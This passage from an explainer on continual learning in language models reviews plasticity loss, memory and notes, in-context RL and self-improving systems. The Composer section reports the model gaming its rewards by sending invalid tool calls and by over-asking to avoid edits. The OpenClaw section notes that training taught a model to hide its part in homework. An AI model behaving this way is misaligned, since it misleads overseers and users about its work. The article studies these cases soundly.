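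Larger models lasted longer. The fitted formula for when the decline begins, counted in blocks of 5 billion tokens, is:

onset = 0.000013 × (number of parameters)^0.83

A model ten times larger can therefore train on only about 6.7 times as many tokens before it declines. The formula predicts a decline after 1.8 trillion tokens for a 1-billion-parameter model and after about 9 trillion for a 7-billion-parameter model. These predictions extrapolate far beyond the sizes tested, and the measured effect was small. Loss of plasticity seems to limit models that train indefinitely, but it doesn't seem to be the main reason developers freeze models today.

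### Sutton's proposed cure

Sutton told Sequoia Capital that catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable" with the right algorithm. He would give every weight its own step size, which the network also learns. Most step sizes would be tiny, so a new example would change only the weights that should change. In the one-weight example, a step size near zero would keep w close to 2, and the network would need other weights to learn task B. Sutton would combine this with new random units, as in continual backpropagation. Javed adds that developers would have to train a new model from scratch rather than apply the method to an existing one, because the network must learn how to learn while it gains knowledge.

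These experiments have not yet shown that the cure for lost plasticity works for a large language model. Dohare's experiments tested plasticity but not whether a network remembered tasks it had stopped practising. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues suggest continual backpropagation as a possible remedy for language models but did not try it. *FIRE* (2026) tested resetting weights during continued pretraining. A full reset worked badly because the new network could not catch up even with one that had lost plasticity. A more careful reset did better. Sutton speaks of combining the parts of his method over the next couple of years.

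The simpler remedies, replaying a little earlier training data and training on the model's own answers, are the ones with direct support in language models. But the experiments behind them each covered one round of training on a large set of examples. Javed says that current methods destroy much of what a model knew when they update the whole model on one example at a time. Sutton's method is meant for that harder case.

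### Most conversations have no score

Even a model that never forgot would need a signal for what to learn from each conversation. A coding agent gets a usable score when its program passes its tests. But if someone asks about a dispute with a landlord and then closes the window, there is no clear score, because they may be satisfied, annoyed or out of time. A "thank you" shows that the user liked the answer, but not that the advice worked. GRPO also compares several answers to the same question, whereas a user normally sees only one. A trained critic could estimate the expected score instead, but it would have to learn from the same unreliable outcomes.

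A model could learn without scores by predicting the text of its conversations, as in pretraining, but it would then learn users' mistakes along with their knowledge. Van de Ven and colleagues note that neural networks usually learn from data that people have selected and cleaned, and can perform much worse without this preparation.

It is also unclear which experiences should change a model's weights. Suppose a user asks for dates with the day first, claims that a landlord can evict anyone without notice, and asks the model to pretend that the year is 1850. The model should probably remember the date format for this user, check the claim about eviction, and drop the pretense when the conversation ends. Brains seem to do some of this sorting themselves, since reward influences which experiences the hippocampus replays, but developers do most of it for language models.

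Javed makes a related complaint that human experts have to decide which of the synthetic data laboratories generate for further training is good. He and Sutton want agents to correct their beliefs from their own later experience. This could work when an agent eventually sees what happened, as a robot does when it slips. It helps much less when a model gives advice about a landlord and the user never comes back to say how it went.

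### A separate model for every user

Lampinen thinks practical limits, such as the cost of updating weights often or differently for each user, may matter more than any flaw in the available methods. A model with 7 billion parameters takes up about 14 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so storing separate copies for a million users would take about 14 million gigabytes. A company using separate copies would also lose the efficiency of answering many users at once with the same weights.

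Low-rank adaptation reduces this burden by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small addition to them. For example, a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has about 16.8 million weights. An addition made from two 4,096-by-8 grids of numbers has only 65,536 values to train, or 0.4% as many. Bethune and colleagues trained all the weights because earlier work had found that methods like low-rank adaptation usually learn new data less well.

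Updating one shared model from everyone's conversations would be cheaper than updating a separate copy for each user, but the shared model might repeat one user's private details to another. Bethune's models memorised the small sets of text they trained on. Separate copies avoid this problem but multiply the testing, because any update can change behaviour that passed an earlier test. Chan points out in *In-context learning can mitigate catastrophic forgetting* that many evaluation and alignment methods assume a single model that stays the same.

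### A world too big to learn in advance

Sutton and Javed support their big world hypothesis by pointing out that the world contains many other agents. Two of the largest AI systems could never fully model each other, because each is as complex as the other. Every agent therefore relies on approximations and has to adjust them as its surroundings change.

Sutton and Javed think simulation does not solve this, because people have to build the simulator and correct it when it is wrong. Sutton's example is the friction and wear in a particular robot's motors. Javed also describes people who lose proprioception, the sense of where their limbs are, after relying on it for decades. They cannot walk at first, but their brains adapt, and over two or three years they can learn to walk again by watching their feet.

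Instead of letting a released model keep learning, a company can retrain it often. Van de Ven and colleagues report that companies tend to retrain networks from scratch on old and new data together. This avoids forgetting, because the old data is included, and loss of plasticity, because each network starts fresh. Dohare and colleagues warn that each run may cost millions of dollars for a large language model. Sutton would rather copy a trained agent and let the copy keep learning.

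The big world argument shows that learning has to continue somewhere, but not necessarily in every running copy. Frequent retraining could be enough for changes that affect many people, such as a new tax law or a new version of a programming language. It is less suited to local and short-lived details. If a company retrains every 30 days, a new fact waits an average of 15 days before training begins, and a two-week project may be over by then. The habits of one small office would also have very little influence among millions of conversations. Javed wants to teach his own copy something specific without competing with 100,000 other users over what the shared model learns.

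## Can context and written notes replace weight learning?

A company can tell a frozen model how its filing system works or which language a client prefers by putting a note in the model's context. The memory features of ChatGPT and Claude work this way. People disagree, though, about whether any amount of text can give a frozen model a skill or concept that its weights lack.

### Notes, skills and searchable memories

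The simplest approach is to keep everything in the context, which holds a million tokens in some models. When the context fills up, the model writes a summary and continues from it, a step called compaction. Details the summary leaves out are lost unless the model has saved them elsewhere. In an Epoch AI benchmark, models play the opening of the same game ten times. For most models, compaction happens after 250,000 tokens, and notes are the only way to keep specific information past that point.

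A note file carries information from one session to the next. In *When Memories Get Good*, a programmer describes keeping a short file called CLAUDE.md, which every new Claude agent receives when it starts. The file points to longer documents that the agent can search as needed. A skill file explains how to do a certain kind of task. *Context Language Models* (2026) describes improving skill files by trial and error. An agent attempts a set of training tasks, and then a second model, or the agent itself, reads the records of those attempts and proposes new skills.

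Memory banks leave more of the work to software. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tested Mem0, a program that extracts facts from each step of a task, stores them, and retrieves the ten most relevant for the next step.

*When Memories Get Good* estimates how long the space for notes would last. Suppose a model has a context of 1 million tokens and needs half of it for the current task. If it does ten tasks a day and writes 1,000 tokens of permanent notes after each, it fills the other half in 50 days. If it writes only 100 tokens per task, the space lasts 500 days. By then the developer will probably have released a new model, which could inherit the notes and shorten them. So an office assistant is probably limited less by storage than by what it can do with its notes.

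### Imitating a learner

Byrnes thinks these methods help a model keep track of information but can't replace the building of new knowledge. His March 2026 essay argues as follows:

1. A true continual learner has one rule for choosing its next action and another for permanently changing its weights. His examples are the deep Q network (an RL system that learned to play Atari games), AlphaZero and the human brain. Such a system can start from nothing, build each thing it learns on the last, and find strategies that nobody has shown it.
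2. Suppose a transformer learns to predict the moves of a deep Q network while that network goes from random play to skill at the Atari game Breakout. The developers then freeze the transformer.
3. The deep Q network would keep improving over the next ten million moves. To do the same, the frozen transformer would have to reproduce in its activations what the other network does by changing its weights millions of times.
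4. An ideal learner with unlimited computing power could search through every possible program and find the deep Q algorithm itself. Training a real transformer finds only the closest match among the computations that a transformer can carry out.
5. The only practical way to find out where millions of updates lead is to carry them out. A system that does so is running the learning algorithm and no longer imitating it.

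Byrnes concludes that a language model can imitate someone who has spent a month studying category theory, a branch of abstract mathematics, but cannot imitate the learning itself, at least not in a way that would extend to someone spending years building a new field. He compares notes to a scratchpad given to a 15-year-old, which would not make up for the 20 years it takes to become a world expert at 35.

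He accepts that a transformer can imitate a small number of weight updates in its activations, so the argument depends on how many updates the learning requires. One commenter trained a small recurrent network on runs of 50 choices to imitate the UCB method for choosing between buttons, and it was still learning successfully at the 100th choice. This shows that an imitator can learn a learning rule and keep applying it beyond the length of its training runs. But UCB only has to keep a count and an average for each button, whereas a deep Q network changes a large set of weights at every step.

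### The linear algebra test

Byrnes often illustrates his view with a thought experiment in which developers train a language model on text without linear algebra or anything that depends on it. They then put one or more linear algebra textbooks in its context and ask difficult questions that the books don't answer directly. Byrnes predicts that the model will fail to answer them and will be unable to develop the subject further.

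His reason is that the concepts depend on one another. For example, a matrix is a grid of numbers, and multiplying a list of numbers by it produces another list. An eigenvector of a matrix is a list that this multiplication only stretches, shrinks or reverses. Someone who doesn't know what multiplying by a matrix means cannot understand the definition of an eigenvector, and a textbook has hundreds of sentences like that one.

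A student with the same books would also be lost at first. After some weeks, her brain would have changed, and sentences that had made no sense would describe familiar things. Byrnes sees a model's own notes as more pages of textbook. He adds that if the student could send her notes back to herself at the start, they would not help much, because she would still have to learn the concepts.

Nobody has run this experiment. As indirect evidence, Byrnes cites the billions of dollars a year that companies spend on pretraining data, and the fact that models tend to do worse in unusual private codebases with many interlocking parts. Both facts fit his account, but the spending has another explanation. Even if a model could learn a subject perfectly from its context, learning it once in training would be cheaper than learning it again in every conversation.

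### Layers and tokens

The most detailed reply to Byrnes is about how a transformer computes. Each token passes through a fixed series of layers. A layer can use what earlier layers computed for previous tokens, but not what later layers computed. For example, layer 4 at the 72nd token cannot use what layer 7 computed at the 12th. The number of layers therefore limits how many reasoning steps can build on one another in a single pass through the network.

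Suppose a model has six layers and needs one layer to work out each new idea from the one before. (Real models have many more layers and don't divide the work so neatly.) If understanding eigenvectors takes ten such steps, the model can't finish in one pass. Adding more textbooks to the context doesn't help, because the network processes their pages in parallel. A model that already learned about matrices during training, and so has that knowledge in its weights, might need only two steps.

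Writing avoids this limit because each token, determined by the last layer's result, goes back in at the first layer. After 1,000 tokens, a calculation in the six-layer model can have gone through up to 6,000 layers in sequence. Both sides accept this, but they disagree about how much understanding carries over from one pass to the next, since each pass transfers only one token from a fixed vocabulary.

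One commenter argued that context could carry enough information for a model to use a new concept. The model could work out what a matrix is, for example, and write an explanation that its own early layers can process easily. Transformers save the keys and values they compute for earlier tokens in the KV cache. The saved values at the end of a good explanation might hold a compact version of the concept, which later tokens could use much as they use weights. RL could reward the model for writing explanations that work for it, and teach it to notice when it has not understood a passage and look for a better one.

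Byrnes answered that textbooks already contain good explanations, and that if no text can make eigenvectors clear to the model within one pass, text the model wrote itself won't either. Another commenter pointed out that the saved values in early layers have had very little processing, so the richest ones are available only to later layers. The first commenter conceded that current models are bad at learning concepts this way and that RL would be an inefficient way to teach them to, but still thought it could happen. They also thought that automating AI research might not require learning as deep as inventing linear algebra.

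The two views lead to different predictions for the linear algebra test. If Byrnes is right, the model should do worse on questions that depend on longer chains of unfamiliar concepts, and extra time to write should help little. Training its weights on the same textbooks should help much more. If his critics are right, writing out more of its reasoning should improve the model's answers, and so should RL that rewards useful explanations.

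Reasoning models can carry out long calculations that they couldn't manage in one pass by writing out the steps. But they mostly use concepts they learned in training, so their success doesn't settle whether context and written notes can replace weight learning.

### Learning from reward in context

In-context RL would be a direct way for a frozen model to learn from experience. The context holds records of earlier attempts and their rewards, and the model's choices improve from one attempt to the next.

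*In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation* (2022) tried to produce this by imitation. It recorded the full histories of RL programs as they learned different tasks, then trained a transformer to predict each action from the history before it. Because the programs improved over time, the transformer had to predict actions slightly better than those already in its context. The trained transformer improved on tasks without any weight changes, and it needed less data than the programs it had imitated.

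Byrnes doubts that such systems learn how to learn. He compares them to a person who watches a friend take 20 tries to beat the final enemy in a video game, then beats it in two. That person has learned how to beat the enemy rather than how to learn. As a test, he suggests cutting off the training histories before the teacher reaches its best play and checking whether the student goes on to find better strategies than any it saw. He said he knew of no in-context system that had done this.

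A later paper, *Reward Is Enough* (2025), claims that ordinary language models are already in-context RL learners. In *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026) tested whether the reward makes any difference. They gave Qwen-3.5-9B the same programming problem up to 50 times. The context included up to ten of the model's earlier programs, each with the share of tests it had passed. They also had the model attempt a set of simulated school science tasks, ten times each.

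The model did better with its earlier attempts in the context than without them. The team then reversed the rewards, so the worst attempts appeared best. A system learning by RL should have started to favor its worst attempts, but the model improved almost as much as before. Random rewards, or none at all, also made little difference.

Kwon and colleagues repeated the test with six models, this time with fixed sets of five earlier programs. In 59.2% of the 360 model-problem combinations, the earlier programs didn't help. In 36.9%, they helped, but the true rewards were no better than random or reversed ones. The true rewards gave the best result in the remaining 3.9%.

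Copying explains part of this pattern. The share of Qwen's programs that matched one of ten stored programs was 16.3% without earlier attempts in the context and 34.3% with them. With rewards added, the share was 30.5%, and labelling every program a failure reduced it only to about 27%. Telling the model not to repeat its failures hardly helped. However, moving the best program to the end of the list raised the rate at which the model reproduced it from 3.0% to 13.2%.

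These results are a reason for caution about filling a model's memory with raw records of failure. Short written summaries of the attempts lowered the copying rate to about 12%, and the team leave open whether rewards matter more when a model learns from summaries. They also did not test very large models, and the much larger Llama model that Demircan's team studied did seem to use rewards in its context. In the science tasks, the model had to answer with a single action and no explanation, which gave it little chance to work out what had gone wrong.

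### Training a model to use its attempts

A model can get better at learning in context if its training rewards that ability. In *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models with GRPO on five games, including Minesweeper, Wordle and blackjack. Each model played the same hidden setup three times in a row and could see its earlier attempts. Its reward was the number of attempts that succeeded.

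Ordinary training treats each attempt separately, so gathering information in a failed attempt earns no reward. Here, that information could increase the reward from later attempts. A run of three attempts that fails twice and then succeeds earns 1, while a run that learns enough from its first failure to succeed on the next two earns 2. GRPO then makes the second run's choices more likely, including those in the failed first attempt.

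The team tested the models on two games that were not in the training set: finding a way through an unknown maze, and Mastermind, in which the player works out a hidden sequence from feedback on guesses. These are the success rates of the 8-billion-parameter model on its third attempt:

| Training | Maze | Mastermind |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 22% | 27% |
| RL on single attempts | 45% | 21% |
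| RL across three attempts | 55% | 59% |

A version with 14 billion parameters matched OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Training also made the 8-billion-parameter model explore more. After failing the maze once, it visited an average of 4.69 new positions on its second attempt, up from 1.64. RL on single attempts raised the average nearly as much, to 4.11, so wider exploration can't explain the whole difference.

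Lin and colleagues provide good evidence that RL can teach a frozen model to use its own experience. It is less clear how far this ability extends. Mastermind resembles Wordle, since both give feedback on guesses at a hidden sequence, so some of that gain could come from a strategy learned in training. Three attempts within 32,000 tokens is also far less experience than months of work would provide, and neither game requires the model to develop a new concept.

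### The Continual Learning Bench

Asawa and colleagues designed their benchmark to measure learning over longer series of realistic tasks. In one of its six areas, a model answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews. The column names are obscure, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for other goods. The model can make up to 15 exploratory queries per question and scores higher if it uses fewer. Halfway through, the database changes, and some of what the model has learned becomes wrong.

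A strong model could score well without learning anything, so the team also run each system with no memory of earlier questions. They define:

gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

For example, if a system scores 0.40 without experience and 0.55 with it, and the maximum is 1, its gain is 0.15 / 0.60 = 25%.

The best of 12 systems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the full history in its context, had a gain of 25.4%. The table compares this simple method with systems that manage memory. In "Notepad", the model updates its own notes at every turn. ACE keeps a set of lessons and revises it after each problem. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

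| Model | Memory | Gain | Cost of a full run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Full history | 25.4% ± 3.6 | $30.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Code, with compaction | 23.9% ± 5.7 | $38.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Notepad | 18.2% ± 3.4 | $31.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | Full history | 20.1% ± 9.1 | $18.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | Mem0 | 20.2% ± 5.9 | $18.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | ACE | 8.6% ± 2.5 | $62.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | Notepad | 7.8% ± 3.0 | $14.3 |
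| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Full history | 6.2% ± 3.8 | $15.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Notepad | 9.4% ± 3.0 | $13.3 |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the full history works better than dedicated memory systems. The full history did better than ACE, and better than a notepad for Sonnet and GPT-5.4. But Mem0 did as well as the full history, and Gemini did slightly better with a notepad. Several of the differences are small compared with the uncertainty.

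The top system clearly learned in two areas, predicting sales and mapping radio transmitters that fall silent for long periods. It gained very little in poker, adapting to a codebase or comparing medical studies. No system found the underlying pattern in the medical studies, although experts had judged it learnable. The team also often saw models keep relying on a wrong early assumption after feedback showed their answers were wrong.

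The maximum score may be out of reach even with ideal use of experience, so a gain of 25% does not mean that a perfect learner would have gained 100%. The benchmark also includes no method that updates weights, so it can't show whether such a method would do better. It does show that the choice of memory system matters, and that current systems can make a model worse at using what it has seen.

### New proofs and new concepts

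Mathematics offers another test of Byrnes's claim that language models are good with concepts from their training but bad at inventing new ones. In the discussion of his essay, he wrote that mathematicians seemed to agree that models, despite their impressive results, had not produced useful new conceptual frameworks.

One commenter cited a newly published system that checks a language model's proofs with Lean, a program that verifies proofs step by step. The commenter thought its success was a sign that language models might be able to train on their own discoveries, but that it probably did not show a model inventing useful concepts.

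A valid proof of a new theorem may combine familiar ideas in a new way without introducing a new concept, and Lean does not check how original the ideas are. A clearer test would be whether a frozen model introduced a useful concept in one piece of work and then relied on it to do other work it could not do before.

Byrnes replied that this system relied on Lean to check whether each proof was valid, whereas people developed mathematics for centuries without anything like it. A model with such a check can try many proofs and keep the valid ones.

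### What ordinary jobs require

*When Memories Get Good* argues that notes may be enough for most jobs, since most don't involve inventing a field of mathematics. In this approach, which it calls "prosaic" continual learning, notes give the model the right information, and greater intelligence comes from the next model a few months later. People need lasting changes in their brains partly because they can keep only about ten things in mind at once, while a model can reread hundreds of pages in seconds. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* compares such substitutes for weight learning to aeroplanes, which fly without flapping their wings.

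Patel is less optimistic in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. He grants that training every model to use a web browser makes sense. But he thinks people underestimate how much of most jobs consists of company-specific skills, and he sees no efficient and reliable way for models to pick these up.

*When Memories Get Good* agrees that notes don't yet work very well. To write a useful note, a model has to distinguish what it has just learned from what was already in its weights, then predict what a fresh copy of itself will need. Models can also misuse notes. In one comparison, Kimi K2.5 kept bringing up an irrelevant note about an apple, while Claude ignored it.

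The essay proposes, but has not tested, an RL method to improve this. After a task, the model writes notes, and a fresh copy uses them on other tasks. The reward is:

reward = combined score on the tasks − penalty × length of the notes

Suppose a 400-token note leads to a score of 0.70 and a 50-token note to 0.68. With a penalty of 0.0001 per token, the reward is 0.70 − 0.04 = 0.66 for the long note and 0.68 − 0.005 = 0.675 for the short one, so training favours the short one. About a tenth of the tasks would be unrelated to the notes, so that the model also learns when to ignore them. *Context Language Models* reports that in RL on context editing, the final score is a weak indicator of which edits helped, and training on notes could have a similar weakness.

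How well notes work will probably depend on the job. A new assistant in an accounts department mostly needs facts and procedures that people can write down using concepts the model already has. *When Memories Get Good* also predicts that coding will need only short notes, but suggests that a factory robot might need a map and a description of every mistake from its earlier trips. Some of what the robot must learn, such as how much force a worn motor needs, is hard to put into words.

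## Which models already learn after release, and who directs it?

Cursor keeps updating the weights of Composer, its coding model, after release. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) explains how the company trains Composer on its users' reactions and can release a new version as often as every five hours. Cursor first used the method on Tab, its model for completing code as a programmer types.

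### Composer's five-hour loop

Developers normally train coding models in simulated projects. A simulated computer can be very realistic, but a simulated programmer is much less so. Cursor therefore uses real programmers and repeats these steps:

1. People work with the current version of Composer, and Cursor's software records how they respond to it.
2. Cursor turns billions of tokens of these interactions into rewards.
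3. The training program works out how to adjust all the weights and produces a new version.
4. Cursor runs the new version on its tests to check that it has not become significantly worse at anything they cover.
5. If the results are good, the new version replaces the old one for people who let Cursor choose their model automatically.

The short cycle keeps the training data fully or almost fully on-policy. Cursor warns that training on older data would be more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps. The rewards are noisy even with fresh data, so each update needs a large batch of interactions.

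Cursor measured the gains for Composer 1.5 in an A/B test, which gives different versions to different users at the same time. Composer's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and response delay fell by 10.3%. The gains are modest, and Cursor published no sample sizes or margins of error. But the results come from users' real work, which is rare in research on continual learning.

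Composer also learned to avoid bad rewards in ways Cursor had not intended. Cursor originally left invalid tool calls out of the training data, and Composer learned to send an invalid call when it was likely to fail at a task. Suppose a success earns 1, a failure earns −1, and Composer succeeds at a certain kind of task 20% of the time. Trying earns 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 on average, while an invalid call earns 0. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures. In this example, an invalid call then earns −1, which is worse than the average for trying.

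In the other, subtler case, part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so the model could avoid a penalty by asking a question instead of making a risky edit. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but the reward function didn't penalize asking too often, and Composer edited less and less. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward function.

Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are harder to get away with among real users than in a simulation, where a cheating model gets a higher score, and that each attempt works like a bug report. That is true only if somebody notices the attempt, and in both cases the reward kept favouring the trick until people rewrote the reward.

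Composer's users supply the tasks and react to the results, while Cursor decides what counts as success. All users share one set of weights, although Cursor is exploring versions for particular organisations. Cursor also expects feedback to become less frequent but clearer as agents work for hours before anyone checks the result.

### Learning from what the user says next

*OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains the model behind OpenClaw, an agent that works on a person's own computer, using whatever happens after each action. If the user replies "you should have checked the file first", the reply shows both that the last action was wrong and what would have been better. A reward of 1 or −1 alone would show only whether the action was good.

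After each action, a second model judges whether the action was good (1), bad (−1) or neither (0). It votes several times, and the majority vote becomes the reward. If the reply contains a useful correction, the judge also turns it into a short hint. The training program adds this hint to the original prompt and measures how the first model's probabilities change. It then trains that model to behave without the hint more like it would with the hint. Researchers call this distilling hindsight into the policy.

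The training signal for each token is:

signal = probability without hint × ln(probability with hint / probability without hint)

Suppose the model's next word is "Edit" with probability 0.6, "Read" with 0.3 and "Ask" with 0.1, and the hint changes these to 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1. The logarithm of the new probability divided by the old one is −1.10 for "Edit", 0.85 for "Read" and 0 for "Ask". In the OpenClaw experiments, Wang's team limited this value to between −1 and 1 so that one hint could not cause an extreme change. Multiplying the limited value by the old probability gives a signal of 0.6 × −1 = −0.60 for "Edit", 0.3 × 0.85 = 0.25 for "Read" and 0 for "Ask". The model becomes less likely to edit straight away and more likely to read first.

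A vague hint can make training unstable, so the program compares several hints and picks the one that least changes the model's list of likely tokens. In a test with a 32-billion-parameter model, picking hints at random raised the number of sessions the model needed from about 12.5 to 16.1.

For the main experiment, another language model played three users. A student wanted homework answers that did not look AI-generated, a teaching assistant wanted detailed grading, and a teacher wanted friendly comments. None of them revealed the preference in the first message of a session. The team trained a 4-billion-parameter model after every 16 examples and counted the sessions until its first reply suited the user three times in a row. These are the averages:

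| Method | One model for all three users | A separate model for each user |
|---|---|---|
| Scores and hints | 10.3 | 15.0 |
| Scores only | 14.1 | 21.1 |
| Hints only | 29.7 | 29.4 |
| Notes (Mem0) | 14.5 | 15.1 |

Scores and hints worked better together than either did alone, partly because many replies, such as a plain "thanks", contain no correction. With separate models, however, learning by changing the weights was no faster than keeping notes. Wang and colleagues suspect that a shared model learned faster because the three preferences are related. It may also have had more conversations to learn from. They add that notes, unlike trained weights, take up context in every later session.

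Each preference could fit in a one-sentence note, so the experiment is weak evidence on whether weights can hold something that notes can't. Real people may also react less consistently than simulated ones. The student's case shows how much the user directs this kind of learning, since the same method trained the model both to hide its part in the homework and to be warm and patient. *HindSearch* (2026) has since adapted the hints to agents that search for information and uses them only on failed attempts.

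### Limiting where new learning goes

Cursor's updates can change every weight in Composer, so the company relies on tests to catch any loss of old abilities. Other researchers try to prevent the loss by restricting which weights an update can change.

Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, used a model in which one layer looks things up in a table of a million memory slots. Each token uses only a few of them. When the model learns something new, the method updates the slots that the new text uses often and ordinary text uses rarely. The score for each slot is:

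share of lookups in the new text × ln((N + 1) / (n + 1))

Here N is the number of samples of ordinary text, and n is the number of those that use the slot. Suppose N is 1,000 and two slots each receive 2% of the lookups. One of them, perhaps involved in grammar, is used in 900 of the samples, so it scores 0.02 × ln(1001/901) = 0.002. The other is used in only four and scores 0.02 × ln(1001/5) = 0.106, so the method would update it first.

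The team taught models of about 1.3 billion parameters 1,000 trivia facts, one at a time, then tested them on other general-knowledge questions. Their scores on those questions fell by 89% when training changed all the weights, by 71% with low-rank adaptation and by 11% with sparse memory updates. The sparse method learned the new facts at least as well as the others. The choice of memory slots mattered, because updating every slot the new text used still caused serious forgetting.

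This resembles Sutton's plan to give most weights a tiny step size, but Sutton wants the network to learn what to protect, and here a fixed rule decides. Lin and colleagues also needed a model built with memory layers. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds them to existing models and again reports minimal forgetting. Both studies taught models facts, so they are weaker evidence about learning a skill.

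*Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) instead varies how often each part of the network changes. In an ordinary transformer, attention responds to every new token, while the weights that store long-term knowledge stay fixed after training. The paper's design, Hope, adds blocks that change at rates in between. If one block updated every 512 tokens and another every 2,048, a text of 8,192 tokens would change the first block 16 times and the second four times. The faster block adapts quickly but soon loses what it learned, while the slower one keeps information longer. Hope also has a component that learns to set its own learning rate and some of the targets it learns from.

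In one test, models learned to translate Manchu and Kalamang, two languages with few speakers, from material in their context. An ordinary model lost almost all the benefit of the material when it learned one language after the other. A version of Hope with three extra memory levels did nearly as well as the ordinary model had done when learning each language separately.

Ordinary transformers were still better than Hope at recalling details from short texts. *VisionHOPE* (2026), which applies the self-modifying component to images, had to control the component's step size to keep it stable. Behrouz and colleagues say they have not solved catastrophic forgetting in general, because a network with limited capacity has to discard something to make room. The translation test took place within a model's context, so it can't show whether an assistant could build up knowledge this way over months.

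### One network that writes weights for another

In *Doc-to-LoRA*, Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026) use one network to write weight changes for another. Moving a document into a model's weights normally takes a separate round of training, in which the model answers questions with the document in its context, then learns to give the same answers without it. The team trained a second network, with 309 million parameters, on many examples of this process. This network reads a new document once and immediately produces a low-rank addition to the language model's weights.

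On questions about short passages, Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters did 82.5% as well with the addition as with the passage in its context. In an easier test, the second network had to store a four-digit number hidden in a long text. It had trained on texts of at most 256 tokens, but its accuracy remained almost perfect up to about 40,000 tokens, well beyond Gemma's context limit of about 8,000. *SHINE* describes another network of this kind, which reuses the frozen model's own parameters.

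Doc-to-LoRA is trained to reproduce how the model behaves when the document is in its context. If Byrnes is right that a model could not understand linear algebra from a textbook in its context, the method would copy that failure into the weights. It reduces the computing resources needed to keep a document's knowledge, but someone still has to decide which documents to keep.

### Who chooses the tasks, the data and the reward?

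In most of the experiments above, researchers decided what the model should learn. Three other systems leave part of that decision to the model:

| System | What changes | What the model chooses | What people supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEAL | Weights | Its training text, or how to vary examples and train on them | Passages or puzzles, correct answers and the training method |
| Absolute Zero | Weights | The problems it practises on | The kinds of problem, the program that checks answers and the reward formula |
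| SICA | The program around the model | Edits to that program | The test tasks, the scoring and the language model |

Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) introduced SEAL in *Self-Adapting Language Models*. The model reads a passage and writes several sets of statements that follow from it. For each set, a copy of the model trains on the statements and then answers questions about the passage without seeing it. The program rewards the model for the set that improved the answers most, by training it to write more like that.

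Training on the passages alone raised the share of questions Qwen2.5-7B answered correctly only from 32.7% to 33.5%. Adding statements the model wrote before RL raised the score to 39.7%. Using statements it wrote after RL instead raised it to 47.0%, slightly above the 46.3% from statements written by GPT-4.1.

In a second experiment, a smaller model chose how to vary the examples in visual puzzles and how to train on them. RL raised its success rate from 20% to 72.5%. However, the test had only eight puzzles, and the team had picked ones that the model could solve with settings designed by people. Those settings scored 100%.

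SEAL depends on people most for measuring success, because every passage needs questions with known answers. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that the model could write its own questions while the passage is still in its context. It could then learn from any text, but if it misread the passage, it might reward itself for learning the mistake.

Testing one set of statements in SEAL took 30 to 45 seconds, so a round of 50 passages with five sets each would take two to three hours if the sets were tested one at a time. As updates accumulated, the model gradually became worse at questions about earlier passages. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) notes that a self-edit could in principle be any program for changing the system, whereas SEAL lets the model choose only the data and settings for a fixed kind of training.

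Absolute Zero (2025) trains a model without a supply of problems. The model both sets and solves short programming problems, such as working out what a program will output for a given input, and software checks the answers by running the code. For each problem it sets, the model earns a reward of 1 minus the solver's success rate, or 0 if the solver never succeeds. A problem solved in two of eight attempts therefore earns 0.75, and one solved in seven of eight earns 0.125. This favours hard problems that the model can still sometimes solve. The developers reported that one 7-billion-parameter model gained about 10 percentage points on average across coding and mathematics tests.

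This works because running a program gives a definite answer, which most conversations lack. Absolute Zero also trains a model before release, though a developer could in principle run it afterwards.

SICA, the Self-Improving Coding Agent, edits its own code, including its tools and the order in which it calls its language model, but does not change the model's weights. It uses its results on benchmark tasks to guide further changes. Its success rate on a set of software problems from SWE-bench rose from 17% to 53%. That gain is large, but it came on tasks that people had already chosen and could score automatically.

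Absolute Zero lets the model choose which problems to practise on, but people set the learning rule, much as a violinist can choose which passage to practise but can't redesign how her synapses change. SICA can rewrite part of its own code but doesn't choose its tasks. People define success in all three systems. Animals don't choose their basic rewards either, but their innate reward circuits work in any situation they meet, while a set of test questions covers only what its writers thought of.

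### Rewards for curiosity

An agent that chooses its own experiences needs a reason to prefer some to others when no outside reward is near, and curiosity rewards provide that reason. In the simplest kind, the agent predicts what will happen next and earns a reward equal to its prediction error, so it seeks out surprises. But random noise is always surprising, so such an agent could spend all its time watching television static.

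Rewarding a drop in prediction error avoids this. If practice with a new tool reduces the agent's error from 0.8 to 0.3, the agent earns 0.5. Its error for the static stays at 0.9, so watching it earns nothing. Absolute Zero's reward for problems of the right difficulty has a similar purpose. With rewards like these, people no longer have to list the tasks, but they still write the reward formula, and the agent may become skilled at things nobody needs.

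### What is built and what is planned

Silver and Sutton propose agents that would learn over months or years, in what they call a "stream of experience". Such an agent could accept a worse result today for a better one later. Their health assistant, for example, could recommend a change in someone's sleep, follow the effects over a season and adjust its advice. Users' feedback would help determine which measurements count as reward, so even this agent would not fully direct its own learning.

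AlphaProof has already learned from its own attempts in formal mathematics, but the health assistant is still only a proposal.

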